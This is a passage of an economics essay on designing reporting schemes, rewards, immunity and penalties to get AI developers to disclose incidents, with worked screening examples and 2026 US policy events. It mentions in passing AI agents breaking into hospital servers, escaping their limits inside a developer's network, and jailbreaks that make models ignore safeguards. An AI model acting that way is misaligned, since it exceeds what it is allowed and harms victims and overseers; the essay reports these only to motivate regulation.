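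In the two-type disclosure example, the screening cost is zero because the low-cost developer would earn 5.56 from either contract. When θ is spread evenly between 1 and 2, the screening cost averages 2.62. The regulator cannot reduce it without changing the depths, because a disclosure contract has only two terms, depth and reward, and the depths alone determine how fast rent must rise as costs fall. Shi and colleagues find the same limit when they hold the reward constant across contracts. Only one separating menu then remains, it covers only some types, and its screening cost no longer shrinks towards zero.

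A third term might therefore help with incident data too. A developer that reports an incident usually also claims to have fixed the cause, and it knows better than anyone how likely the fix is to hold. A regulator could let it choose between a demanding retest at no charge and a lighter one that requires a deposit, which it would lose if the fix failed. Developers confident in their fixes would tend to choose the deposit. Nobody appears to have tried this with AI incidents, and it would work only if the developer could not tamper with the retest. Shi and colleagues similarly assume that applicants can decide whether to take part and which contract to choose, but cannot alter the data.

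## Rewards, immunity and the penalty for staying silent

In the running example, the reward t is like cash in that each unit costs the regulator one unit and is worth one unit to any developer. But few governments will pay AI companies for admitting failures, so a real scheme would probably rely on other rewards, which some developers value more than others.

### What a regulator can offer

| Reward | Who values it most | What the regulator gives up |
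|---|---|---|
| Money | All developers equally | Public funds or members' fees |
| Reduced penalties | Developers with the greatest legal exposure | Fines and some deterrence |
| Lighter oversight | Developers under heavy supervision, or with something to hide | Information from inspections |
| Procurement preference | Developers that sell to government | Some freedom to choose the best supplier |

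Lighter oversight is an odd reward for disclosure, because the regulator learns about one failure by giving up information about others. A developer could report a small problem to avoid an inspection that would have found a large one. Procurement preference is hard to grade by depth of disclosure, because a company either wins a government contract or loses it, and a developer with no government business will ignore the offer. A pooled-incident body can also offer access to other members' reports, which it can copy at almost no cost.

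A deposit can partly replace cash rewards. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggests that developers pay a deposit before joining a reporting framework and recover it in stages if they take part in good faith. In the running example, suppose each developer deposits 55.56, then recovers all of it for depth 10 or 11.11 for depth 3.33. After paying, each developer faces the same choice as under the cash menu. But the low-cost developer ends up 50 worse off than if it had never paid the deposit, and the high-cost developer 55.56 worse off, so neither would pay it without a strong outside reason, such as a licence that depends on it.

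### A discount for coming forward

Law enforcers have long treated people who confess more leniently than people they catch. Kaplow and Shavell (1991), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how much lower the sanction for those who confess should be. In their basic model, people decide whether to commit a harmful act. An authority examines a fraction p of them and imposes a sanction s on those it finds committed the act, so an offender who keeps quiet expects to pay ps. The authority then lets offenders report the act, pay a fixed sum r and avoid examination.

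If r equals ps, or is slightly less, every offender reports. Offenders pay about the same on average as before, so nobody becomes noticeably more willing to commit the act. The authority saves money because it doesn't need to examine people who have reported. If 30 of 100 developers have had an incident and report it, an authority that examines a tenth of the rest carries out seven examinations instead of ten. Risk-averse offenders also gain, because they exchange an uncertain penalty for a known payment.

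The discount on the fine must be large to persuade developers to report. Suppose a regulator discovers one unreported incident in ten and fines the developer 50. Staying silent then costs the developer 5 on average, so it will report only if reporting costs 5 or less. If the regulator halved the fine for developers that report, they would still pay 25. The discount has to be at least 90 per cent, and more if reporting itself is expensive. At the same rate of discovery, California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation makes the average cost of silence $100,000, which is probably small compared with the legal risk of a candid report on a serious breakout.

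Kaplow and Shavell also let the acts differ in seriousness, so an offender can hide a grave act by reporting a minor one. The authority should then reserve its heaviest sanction for false reports and examine reports of minor acts more often than reports of serious ones. Suppose reporting a serious incident costs 20, reporting a minor one costs 5, and the authority can take at most 100 from anyone. It should examine a fifth of those who report nothing, about 16 per cent of those who report a minor incident and none of those who report a serious one. Someone hiding a serious incident would then expect to pay 20 whether they reported nothing or a minor incident, the same as if they had told the truth.

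The basic model treats reporting as free, but an AI developer compares the cost of silence with the sanction for reporting plus the cost of the disclosure. Including the disclosure cost makes full immunity easier to defend than it first appears. If silence costs 5 on average, a high-cost developer would disclose to a depth of 2.24 in return for full immunity, because a disclosure of that depth costs it 5. It would be no better off than if it had stayed silent, so it would have as much reason to prevent incidents as before, whereas immunity weakens deterrence when the regulator asks for little disclosure in return.

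The chance of discovery also differs between developers. An agent that breaks into a hospital's servers leaves a victim who may notice, while an agent that escapes its limits inside its developer's own network may leave no outside trace. Robert Innes showed in 2000 that when offenders differ in this way, it is best for only some of them to report. Suppose the fine is 50, and the regulator discovers half of one developer's unreported incidents but only a tenth of another's. The expected fine for staying silent is then 25 for the first developer and 5 for the second. A charge of 5 for reporting would lead both to report, but it would cut the first developer's expected cost of an incident from 25 to 5, which would remove much of its reason to take care. A charge of 25 preserves both developers' incentives to take care, but only the first will report.

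That second charge works poorly for a regulator that wants incident data, because the incidents the regulator was least likely to find go unreported. It would have good reason to set the charge lower than a police force would, even though this would weaken deterrence somewhat.

### Silence in the running example

In the running example so far, a developer that took neither contract lost nothing. Suppose instead that a developer faces an expected penalty for staying silent, which it avoids by taking either contract. The participation constraint then allows a contract to leave the developer with a loss, as long as the loss is no larger than the expected penalty. The table gives the best menu for several patterns of penalty.

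| Expected penalty for silence | Low-cost developer (q, t) | High-cost developer (q, t) | Regulator's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 55.56 | 3.33, 11.11 | 33.33 |
| 5 on every developer | 10, 50.56 | 3.33, 6.11 | 38.33 |
| 10 on every developer | 10, 45.56 | 3.33, 1.11 | 43.33 |
| 10 on low-cost developers only | 10, 55.56 | 3.33, 11.11 | 33.33 |
| 10 on high-cost developers only | 10, 50 | 4.47, 10 | 42.36 |
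| 20 on high-cost developers only | 10, 50 | 5, 5 | 47.5 |

A uniform penalty of 5 for staying silent lowers both rewards by 5 and leaves both disclosure depths unchanged. The regulator saves money but gets no extra information, because the low-cost developer is just as tempted by the shallow contract as before. If the penalty rose above 11.11, the reward for the shallow contract would become a charge. With a penalty of 20, the high-cost developer would pay 8.89 and bear disclosure costs of 11.11, for a total of 20. This is Kaplow and Shavell's rule again, with the cost of disclosure counted as part of the sanction.

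A penalty for silence that falls only on low-cost developers has no effect. Their reward stays high because they can take the shallow contract, which is better for them than silence even without a penalty.

A penalty of 10 that falls only on high-cost developers does increase disclosure. The regulator can now pay the high-cost developer 10 less than its cost, so the reward on the shallow contract is q₂² − 10. A low-cost developer that took this contract would make q₂²/2 − 10, which is a loss at the original depth of 3.33. The regulator can therefore deepen the shallow contract without paying the low-cost developer any rent until q₂²/2 reaches 10, at q₂ = 4.47. It stops there because another unit of depth would gain it about 1 from the high-cost developer but add about 4.5 to the low-cost developer's reward.

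If the penalty falls only on high-cost developers and is between 12.5 and 50, the regulator gets depths of 10 and 5, the same as it would choose if it could see costs, and pays no rent. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier case where the developer with good logs had an extra fixed cost. A low-cost developer normally gains by overstating its cost. But if high-cost developers have a worse alternative to joining, a developer that overstates its cost also overstates how badly it needs the contract, so the regulator pays it less. The gain and the loss can cancel out, an effect that Tracy Lewis and David Sappington named countervailing incentives in 1989.

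Penalties above 50 are too high. If the penalty on high-cost developers were 60, the regulator would try to charge them so much for joining that they would rather pretend to have low costs. To stop them, it would raise the low-cost developer's depth to 10.95, beyond the point where further detail is worth its cost. In 2000, Bruno Jullien extended the theory to any pattern of outside options, including those in which a developer in the middle of the range is the closest to leaving.

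A regulator that cannot see disclosure costs cannot aim a penalty at high-cost developers, but the penalty might still fall hardest on them. A lawsuit raises a developer's cost of disclosure and may also expose its logs, which makes silence riskier. The opposite is also plausible, because orderly logs lower the cost of disclosure and also prove that the developer knew about an incident it did not report. In that case the penalty falls hardest on low-cost developers, where it has the least effect.

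Even a uniform penalty can bring developers into the scheme. In the earlier example, joining cost each developer 20 before it disclosed anything, and the regulator did better to leave high-cost developers out. An expected penalty of 5 for silence reduces the net cost of joining to 15, below the threshold of 16.67, so the regulator would include them again. This assumes the regulator does not count fines from silent developers as a gain.

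### When the regulator cannot pay

With a penalty of 20 on every silent developer, the best menu still pays the low-cost developer 35.56 for depth 10. A regulator with no budget for rewards cannot offer that menu. *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy* (Wei and Zou, 2026) studies the same restriction in Baron and Myerson's setting. The regulator may tax a monopolist with hidden costs but may not subsidise it. This restriction is common in practice. For example, European state-aid rules forced a ferry operator serving Corsica to repay €220 million.

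A regulator that can pay subsidies can use them to reward a low-cost firm for charging a low price. Wei and Zou show that without subsidies, the regulator has to offer a weaker reward, the freedom to set prices. They separate two costs of hidden information. The first is information rent, which moves money from the regulator to the firm and matters only to the extent that the regulator values the firm's profit less than consumers' gains. The second arises because a regulator that cannot pay a low-cost firm has to let it sell less at a higher price, so some trades that would have benefited everyone never happen. That loss remains even if the regulator values profit as much as consumers' gains.

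Under some simple conditions, the best policy Wei and Zou find is a "progressive price cap". The regulator doesn't tax prices up to a benchmark, and above it charges a tax that rises with the price. When customers respond little to price and high costs are common, the regulator may do best not to intervene.

The equivalent for incident data is a schedule that charges developers for shallow reports and lets them file deep ones free. Suppose every developer that stays silent expects to lose 20. The best menu of this kind offers a choice between depth 5.73 with no charge and depth 2.67 with a charge of 12.87. The low-cost developer chooses the deeper report, but it discloses little more than half of what it would have disclosed for cash. The only reward the regulator has left is to require less disclosure, so it has to give up some of the data it wanted.

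| Arrangement, with a penalty of 20 for silence | Low-cost developer's depth | High-cost developer's depth | Regulator's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu with cash rewards | 10 | 3.33 | 53.33 |
| Menu with charges only | 5.73 | 2.67 | 48.45 |
| Same unpaid duty for everyone | 4.47 | 4.47 | 44.72 |

The charges-only menu beats the uniform duty only because the regulator counts the charges as income. Average depth is 4.20 under the menu and 4.47 under the duty, so a safety agency that cares only about what it learns, and whose fines go to the treasury, would choose the duty. This is a better argument for mandates like California's than the usual argument that they are simple. Where nobody can pay for depth, a menu may offer little advantage over a uniform duty, at least in an example where the two types are equally common and each unit of depth is worth the same.

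### Why immunity differs from money

Immunity could substitute for cash rewards. It needs no budget, and legal exposure is one of the main reasons developers withhold incident data. The term covers two protections that work differently.

A promise that nobody will use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it lowers the cost of disclosure. Suppose it reduced the high-cost developer's θ from 2 to 1.5. The best shallow contract would then require depth 5 instead of 3.33, and the regulator's average payoff would rise from 33.33 to 37.5. The low-cost developer's rent would rise from 5.56 to 6.25 because the shallow contract would be more generous. California's exemption of incident reports from its public records law is a mild version of this protection.

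The other is a safe harbour, which reduces the penalty for the incident. Its value as a reward depends on how much the developer stood to lose. Suppose the regulator waives a share m of the penalties a developer expects to face, L, with a larger share for a deeper disclosure. The developer's gain is mL − θq²/2. Dividing by L gives m − (θ/L)q²/2 and doesn't change which contract the developer prefers. Under a menu of immunity, a developer therefore behaves as though its type were θ/L, its cost of disclosure relative to its legal exposure.

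The sorting now depends on a comparison the regulator probably cannot make. If the low-cost developer's exposure is 20, it would disclose to a depth of at most 6.32 in exchange for full immunity.

- If the high-cost developer's exposure is 30, it would go to 5.48. The order is as intended, but the gap between the two has narrowed.
- If its exposure is 40, twice the low-cost developer's, it would also go to 6.32, and no menu of immunity can tell them apart.
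- If its exposure is 60, it would go to 7.75, and the high-cost developer becomes the one that discloses more.

High exposure and high disclosure costs are likely to go together, since a developer that expects lawsuits over an incident has both more to gain from immunity and more to fear from writing the facts down. With a reversal, the developers with the most serious incidents would hand over the most, which isn't necessarily bad. But the regulator could no longer infer from a deep disclosure that the developer's disclosure costs were low, and it would grant the most immunity in the worst cases. The same pattern would affect proposals to protect developers from tort suits over their users' misuse if they opt in to oversight by private bodies, because that protection is worth most to the developers that expect the most misuse.

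The regulator could avoid the problem by granting the same immunity to every developer that files a basic report, and rewarding deeper reports with something whose value doesn't depend on legal exposure. Greater exposure among high-cost developers would then help the regulator, as the targeted penalty does in the running example. The regulator would again need cash or a close substitute, but less of it.

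All of this assumes that L is substantial, which courts have yet to settle. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that legal experts doubt existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough for the federal government to act on harm done by AI agents. There are few precedents on how careful a developer must be, or on how to divide the blame between the developer and the customer who deployed the model. If developers turn out not to be liable, immunity is worth nothing to them. Immunity still has value while liability is uncertain, because a company may give up a lot to avoid even a small chance of a ruinous judgment.

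### Fryer's two tracks

In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a March 2026 article in *The Wall Street Journal*, the Harvard economist Roland Fryer applied screening to AI regulation more broadly. He starts from the premise that regulators don't know a firm's costs, motives or daily conduct, and that the firm is ready to exploit this. Companies he works with dropped hiring algorithms that chose on merit more reliably than people did, because the legal exposure was not worth it. He proposes that firms choose between two regulatory tracks. A firm on the open track gets lighter compliance duties in exchange for full transparency to a certified auditor. A firm on the closed track discloses nothing but is strictly liable, meaning that it pays for any harm it causes, even if it was not careless, with penalties set to match the cost to society.

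The hidden type is now how dangerous a firm's systems are, instead of what disclosure costs it. Safe firms are supposed to choose the open track, and risky firms to avoid the auditor and accept liability.

To satisfy the incentive constraints, the audit has to impose a large expected loss on risky firms that choose the open track. Suppose a safe firm causes expected harm of 10 and a risky firm 50, that transparency costs either of them 6, and that the open track carries no strict liability. The safe firm would pay 6 on the open track and 10 on the closed one, so it chooses the open track, as intended. The risky firm would pay 50 on the closed track and 6 plus its expected loss from the audit on the open one, so it stays off the open track only if that expected loss is more than 44. If the auditor finds the hidden danger half the time, the punishment must be more than 88. With a punishment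 of only 40, the risky firm would expect to pay 26 on the open track, and both firms would choose it.

Strict liability therefore makes sorting harder in this arrangement. It costs risky firms the most, so attaching it to the track designed for them gives them a reason to choose the other one. The more dangerous the firm, the stronger that reason and the better the audit has to be. If both tracks carried strict liability, it would not affect which one a firm chose, and sorting would depend entirely on the audit.

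Swapping the liability between the tracks makes the menu work without an auditor. Firms on the light track face strict liability, which they can avoid by accepting a demanding compliance regime that costs them 30. The safe firm chooses strict liability because it expects to pay only 10 for harm, while the risky firm chooses compliance because it would otherwise expect to pay 50. Any compliance cost between 10 and 50 separates them, for the same reason that careful drivers choose a large excess on their insurance. Strict liability can separate the firms by itself only if it applies to the track meant for safe firms. The swap also suits incident data, since the demanding regime could include full logs, which the riskiest firms would then supply. However, people harmed by those firms would find it harder to recover their losses.

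Even the swapped version works only if firms pay for the harm they cause and judge their own risk correctly. Suppose the risky firm's expected harm of 50 is a one-in-ten chance of causing harm of 500. If the firm has only 200 in assets, it expects to pay 20 under strict liability, so it will choose the light track. Guerreiro and co-authors stressed how limited liability interferes with charges equal to the social cost of AI in early work on such charges. A firm with ample assets would also choose the light track if it believed its chance of causing harm was one in fifty.

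Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that such charges fail to reach the best outcome for society when developers hold different beliefs about risk that the regulator cannot observe. They propose that the regulator first decide whether to allow immediate release or require a restricted trial, then use the trial's results to approve or withdraw the system. In their model, this reaches the best outcome. The approach gathers evidence directly instead of sorting firms by their choices, which seems sensible for a technology that keeps surprising its developers.

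### The White House turns from threats to promises

The US federal government tried threats first. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the government would not shield AI labs from liability (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed its model's visa applications, the White House task force known as the Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure and warned that it would not tolerate delay. Its statement named no penalty or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

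The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day window to decide how the government should handle the technology. It did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary who is to build the reporting system, must give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

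On 12 November the task force changed direction and recommended that federal agencies ease their cyber liability policies to encourage AI companies to report critical incidents. It urged the agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months and possibly longer. Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, attributes this to an administration official who asked not to be named because the meeting was private. The official said the old standards for acting on cyber episodes might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing important information.

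Threats and promises both affect a developer's incentive to report, which is the difference between what it expects to lose by staying silent and what it expects to lose by reporting. The November advice reduces the expected loss from reporting. If agencies eased their policies for every developer, including those that stayed silent, the expected loss from silence would fall too, and the incentive could disappear. The October warning should have raised the expected loss from silence, but without a stated penalty it is hard to say by how much.

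The protection also binds only federal agencies, not California's attorney general, who has already sued OpenAI, or private plaintiffs. A developer reporting to Washington would still have to consider what a state court might do with the report. Eastland also describes no link between the protection and the depth of disclosure. If a short notice earns the same protection as full logs, both types in the running example will file the short notice. A 12-month limit also leaves it unclear what happens to a candid report after the limit expires.

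Audits could make it riskier for developers to stay silent about incidents. On 3 December the White House published commitments by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The audits would strengthen the incentive to report only if developers expected the auditors to find unreported incidents and the government to learn of them.

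GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours for candid, early reporting, alongside measures that would increase the expected penalty for silence. Wider mandatory reporting would make silence about a near miss an offence in its own right, and better methods of tracing an agent to its developer would raise the chance of discovery. In the earlier example, the regulator found one unreported incident in ten and imposed a fine of 50, so a developer would accept a charge of no more than 5 for reporting. If better tracing raised the rate of discovery to one in two, the acceptable charge would rise to 25. Halving the fine for reporters would then be just enough to induce disclosure from a developer that lost nothing else by it, and the regulator could keep much more of its deterrent during the pilot.

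## Differences other than cost: how many incidents a developer has and how hard it looks

In the running example, every developer has one incident to report and knows about it, so only the cost of disclosure is hidden from the regulator. Real developers also know how many incidents they have had and how serious these were, though some know less than they should because they have not looked for incidents.

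### Equal costs, different numbers of incidents

Suppose two developers both have low disclosure costs (θ = 1), but last year one had two incidents and the other had ten. The regulator pays for each report at the rate in the best menu, 55.56 for depth 10, and each report costs the developer 50. The developer with two incidents makes a profit of 11.1, while the one with ten makes 55.6, five times as much, because its systems failed more often. Paying per report also gives both developers a reason to report trivial or invented incidents.

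A flat reward has the opposite fault. Suppose each report costs a developer 50, and the regulator pays each developer 300 a year for full reporting, enough to cover six incidents. The developer with two incidents spends 100 and keeps 200, while the developer with ten would have to spend 500 and so declines the contract. If the regulator cannot tell how many incidents there were, the developer with ten can do better by accepting the contract and reporting only a few, because further reports add to its costs but not to its reward.

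Combining a payment per report with a lump sum does not solve the problem. The regulator could pay exactly 50 for each deep report, so that nobody profits from an extra incident, and pay the information rent as a yearly lump sum. But a low-cost developer would gain 5.56 per incident under the shallow contract, so keeping it on the deep contract takes a lump sum of 11.1 if it has two incidents and 55.6 if it has ten. The regulator does not know how many incidents a developer has, so it must either overpay the developer with two or accept shallow reports from the developer with ten.

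The number of reports is also a poor guide to safety. These three developers would look identical to the regulator:

| Developer | Incidents | Incidents it found | Reports it filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Poorly monitored | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Concealing | 10 | 10 | 2 |

A higher reward per report might bring out the eight incidents that the concealing developer is holding back. The poorly monitored developer has nothing more to report until it pays to look for incidents. If it looked and reported honestly, its reports would rise from two to ten, and anyone who judged developers by the number of reports would think it had become five times as dangerous. OpenAI was in a similar position over the Medicare breach until it reviewed its past runs.

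### Why developers no longer line up

The basic menu works because the regulator can rank developers from low cost to high. Suppose the regulator offers a yearly reward for reporting every incident to an agreed depth. A developer with n incidents then has a total cost of nθq²/2, so its choice depends only on nθ. A low-cost developer (θ = 1) with four incidents and a high-cost developer (θ = 2) with two both have nθ = 4, so they will choose the same contract from any such menu. The low-cost developer supplies twice as many reports, and the regulator would be wrong to infer from its choice that it is a high-cost developer.

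One instrument cannot separate every type when types differ in several hidden traits, as Rochet and Choné (1998) note in *Ironing, Sweeping, and Multidimensional Screening*. Such problems can still be manageable. For types with two hidden traits and a single instrument, Calagua (2023), in *Reducing incentive constraints in bidimensional screening*, reduces the number of incentive constraints to check by comparing how much each type values a little more of the instrument.

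Seriousness causes a different problem, because disclosure costs can vary between incidents at the same company. A developer might have θ = 1 for a harmless near miss and θ = 2 for a breach over which the victim could sue. If the regulator offers the menu report by report, this developer will hand over full logs on the near miss and a short account of the breach. Developers then can't be classed as low-cost or high-cost, and the regulator gets the most detail on the incidents that are least costly to disclose.

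A regulator with two instruments can do more, but it can no longer rank developers on a single scale. Suppose it values both breadth of search (x) and depth of analysis (y) at 10 a unit. One developer, the finder, has well-organised logs but few staff to analyse them, and its costs are x²/2 + y². Another, the analyst, has the reverse strengths and costs of x² + y²/2. If the regulator knew which was which, it would ask the finder for x = 10 and y = 5, ask the analyst for x = 5 and y = 10, and pay each its cost of 75. If it doesn't know, it can offer both contracts and get the same result. The finder would spend 112.5 on the analyst's contract and lose 37.5, and the analyst would lose the same amount on the finder's, so each choosing its own contract leaves neither with a rent.

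A third developer, an all-rounder, has costs of x²/2 + y²/2. It could take either of those contracts for 75 and spend only 62.5, so it has to earn a rent of 12.5. Asking only the finder for less analysis would not reduce that rent, because the all-rounder would take the analyst's contract instead. The regulator has to lower the finder's y and the analyst's x together. If the three developers are equally common, it does best to lower both from 5 to 4, which reduces the all-rounder's rent to 8.

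In the two-type menu, the regulator knew in advance that the low-cost developer would be tempted to pretend its costs were high. Here, which developer is tempted to pretend depends on the contracts offered. *The Economics of Multidimensional Screening* (Rochet and Stole, 2003) attributes the difficulty to the lack of a fixed ranking of types, not to the number of traits. In its example with two buyers and two goods, the seller sometimes has to distort what one buyer gets even though neither buyer earns a rent, which cannot happen when types are ranked.

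### Shutting some developers out and giving others the same contract

With many types, two hidden traits also change who takes part. *Multiproduct Nonlinear Pricing* (Armstrong, 1996) showed that a firm selling several products will choose to exclude some low-value customers. *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years* (Rochet, 2024) gives a short version of the reasoning, which also applies to incident data.

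With one trait, θ is spread evenly from 1 to 2 and the regulator uses the reward schedule derived earlier. If it cuts every reward by 0.1, the developers with θ above 1.982 leave. They are 1.8 per cent of the total, and each was worth 22.2 to the regulator. The cut therefore leaves the regulator worse off, since averaged over all developers it loses 0.40 and saves about 0.10.

Suppose there are two tasks, the cost of each varies independently from 1 to 2, and the regulator pays for each task on the same schedule. If the regulator cuts the total reward by 0.1, only developers with nearly the highest cost on both tasks leave, about one in 6,000. The regulator loses 0.007 and saves 0.10, so it should make the cut and keep cutting until it has excluded a noticeable group. With two hidden traits, then, the regulator excludes some developers even when joining is free, whereas in the earlier example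 it excluded high-cost developers only when joining was expensive.

Many of the remaining developers will share contracts, which economists call bunching. When developers differ in only one trait, bunching arises only if the distribution of types is irregular, but Rochet and Choné found that it is normal when they differ in several. Part of the reason is that a developer whose costs are midway between the finder's and the analyst's earns the average of their two profits on any contract. Any contract that is profitable for this developer is therefore profitable for at least one of the other two, and the regulator may do better to give the whole group the same terms.

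In Rochet and Choné's main example, the seller offers a full range of products to customers with strong tastes and a limited choice to the rest. McCann and Zhang (2023) proved in *Comment on “Ironing, Sweeping and Multidimensional Screening”* that the published solution is internally inconsistent. According to Rochet, the pattern still holds after the correction. For incident data, it would mean tailored terms for developers with low costs of every kind and one or two standard packages for the others.

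In the basic menu, the lowest-cost developer discloses as much as it would if the regulator knew its cost. This may not hold when developers differ in more than one way. In a preliminary paper, *Regulating a multiproduct and multitype monopolist*, Szalay (2010) finds that a regulator facing a firm with two hidden costs may distort the output of even the most efficient producers.

### What makes a developer look

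Suppose each developer has ten undiscovered incidents in its records, and finding a share s of them costs 100s², because each is harder to find than the last. A low-cost developer makes a profit of 5.56 on every report, so it searches until s = 0.28 and finds about three. Finding all ten would cost it 100 and let it supply reports worth 1,000 to the regulator, at a disclosure cost of 500. A high-cost developer does not search at all, because the best menu saves money by paying it exactly its cost of disclosure, which leaves no profit to cover the cost of searching.

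Penalties can discourage firms from looking for problems. During a costly environmental review, the Coors Brewing Company discovered that beer spilled at its plant in Golden, Colorado, was causing illegal ethanol emissions. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines, although it would never have known about the emissions without the review. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) starts from this case. In its model, a firm must pay to investigate before it can fix anything, and the investigation leaves documents that make the regulator more likely to catch the firm.

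Suppose a flaw causes harm of 100. Looking for it costs 20 and fixing it costs 60, so society gains if the firm does both. The regulator detects an unfixed flaw 30 per cent of the time if the firm has looked for it, and 15 per cent of the time if it hasn't. With a fine of 333, a firm that has found the flaw faces an expected fine of 100, so it will pay 60 to fix it. But a firm that hasn't looked faces an expected fine of only 50, and looking and fixing would cost it 80, so it chooses not to look.

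Doubling the fine for everyone would make the firm investigate. It would also lead a firm to spend 150 repairing a flaw that did 100 in harm, since the expected fine for leaving it would be 200. Pfaff and Sanchirico's benchmark solution is a fine of 333 for firms that investigated and 667 for firms that did not, so that both expect to pay 100.

The regulator seldom sees how hard a firm looked, so they propose three signs it could use instead:

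- **How the regulator found out.** Suppose incriminating documents turn up in 70 per cent of detections at firms that investigated and 20 per cent at firms that didn't. A fine of 133 when there is a document and 800 when there is none makes the expected fine 100 for both. (The article gives the lower fine as a third of the harm, but the sums balance only at one and a third times the harm.)
- **Whether the firm disclosed.** Only a firm that has looked can make a verifiable disclosure. It pays 100 for an unfixed flaw it discloses, against 667 for one the regulator finds.
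- **Whether the firm would have fixed the flaw had it known.** An extra fine applies to harms that were cheap enough to put right, so the firm pays for its ignorance. Criminal law usually does the reverse and punishes firms more for what they knew.

If documents counted as a sign of effort, an AI developer would pay a lower fine when an investigator reconstructed a breach from the developer's own logs and a much higher one when no logs existed, though a company's lawyers might expect the opposite.

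Disclosure is the easiest sign to observe and to manipulate. A firm may disclose a minor harm to hide a serious one, as in Kaplow and Shavell's model. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) found that the violations American firms disclosed in the period it studied were minor compared with those that official audits uncovered. Some firms are also right not to investigate, because they have little reason to expect a problem. These firms have nothing to disclose, so the regulator still has to audit firms that have done nothing wrong.

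A duty to disclose can discourage firms from looking for risks. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) compares firms that must publish what they learn about their products with firms that may stay silent. Consumers gain from publication once the information exists, but firms gather more of it when they can keep bad results to themselves. The difference disappears under strict liability, because firms then pay for the harm whether or not consumers knew of the risk. Extending mandatory reporting to near misses could therefore make developers look less hard for them, which is a reason to combine it with rules on what developers must log and review.

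### When rewards reduce care

A developer that profits from reporting an incident has less reason to prevent it. Suppose an incident costs a developer 8 in repairs and lost work, and preventing it costs 5. Without a reward, the developer pays for prevention. If it makes a profit of 5.56 on the report, the incident's net cost falls to 2.44, which is less than the cost of prevention, so the developer is better off letting the incident happen. In the best menu, only low-cost developers earn that profit, so the incentive to prevent incidents weakens most at the companies with the best records.

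Immunity can have the same effect without any payment. Pfaff and Sanchirico discuss a 1996 argument by Dana that immunity for violations found in a firm's own audits weakens the firm's reason to prevent them. They answer that a regulator can encourage looking without this side effect by raising the penalty for firms that do not look.

In the search example, how hard a developer looks depends on how much more an unreported incident costs it than a reported one, while how much care it takes depends on whether a reported incident still leaves it worse off than no incident. Suppose each unreported incident costs a developer 20 on average, and each reported one costs it 5, including the work of disclosure. The developer gains 15 by finding each incident, so it searches until s = 0.75, but it still loses 5 on every incident it reports.

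This works only if the penalty of 20 also covers incidents the developer never noticed. If the penalty applies only to incidents it knew about and withheld, finding an incident only costs it 5, so it will not look for any. California's deadline has the same weakness because it runs from discovery.

Tian (2026), in *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions*, shows that hidden information and hidden effort can together cause a larger or smaller loss than the sum of the losses each would cause alone. A regulator therefore cannot calculate its total loss by adding a separate allowance for poor monitoring to the 4.17 it loses because of hidden costs in the running example.

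### Counting reports and explaining them

A regulator can easily count incident notices and check that logs arrived, but it takes an expert to judge whether a root-cause analysis found the real cause. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output. If people divide their attention between several tasks, paying for the measurable one draws effort away from the others.

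A hypothetical safety team has 400 hours and plenty of near misses on file. A notice takes five hours and a root-cause analysis takes 100. On a flat fee, a team with no strong preference might divide its time evenly and produce 40 notices and two analyses. A small reward per notice would lead it to write 80 notices and no analyses. If one analysis is worth as much to other developers as 50 notices, the value of the output falls from 140 to 80, while the number of reports the regulator receives rises from 42 to 80.

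The regulator could also reward analyses, at 20 or more times the rate for a notice. It would then get documents with the right headings but perhaps little analysis. When the valuable task is hard to measure, the regulator may do better to keep all rewards weak, even though developers would then search less for incidents.

Alternatively, the developer could file notices and preserve logs while an outside body investigates the causes. The developer would then have no analysis to neglect. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack was a step in this direction.

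### One liability schedule in place of a menu

Regulators could also encourage developers to look by making liability depend on how well they had looked. Poggi and Strulovici (2020), in *Liability Design with Information Acquisition*, consider a firm deciding whether to launch a product that may be dangerous. The firm has a private estimate of the risk and can pay for more evidence before deciding. A regulator might offer a menu of liability contracts so that firms with different private estimates choose different terms in advance.

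They prove that the regulator never needs a menu, because a single schedule, the same for every firm, produces the same launch decisions as any reasonable menu. Suppose that under a menu one firm launches after evidence equivalent to 10 clean tests and owes 80 if the product causes damage, while another launches after 20 and owes 50. The regulator can instead publish a schedule with a penalty of 80 after 10 tests, 50 after 20 and the maximum after any other number. Each firm can still do what it did before, and it has no new reason to do otherwise, because the only launch points that avoid the maximum penalty were already available to it on the menu. If two firms launched on the same evidence, they must already have owed the same penalty under the menu, or one of them would have misstated its risk to get the lower one.

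The proof depends on several conditions:

- Liability has a cap below the full damage, and the firm pays only if damage occurs.
- After the damage, the regulator can see what evidence the firm had when it launched.
- The regulator can commit itself fully to the announced penalties.
- Under the menu, firms launch when the evidence is good enough and abandon the product when it is bad enough.

The penalty schedule should generally not be flat. Poggi and Strulovici show that charging every firm the maximum penalty leads to too little testing when the ratio of harm to social benefit exceeds the ratio of the capped penalty to the firm's profit. A penalty that falls as the evidence improves can induce more testing. Under any such schedule, firms that privately believe their product is riskier test more before launching it. This may not hold if the regulator also charges fees that do not depend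 on damage.

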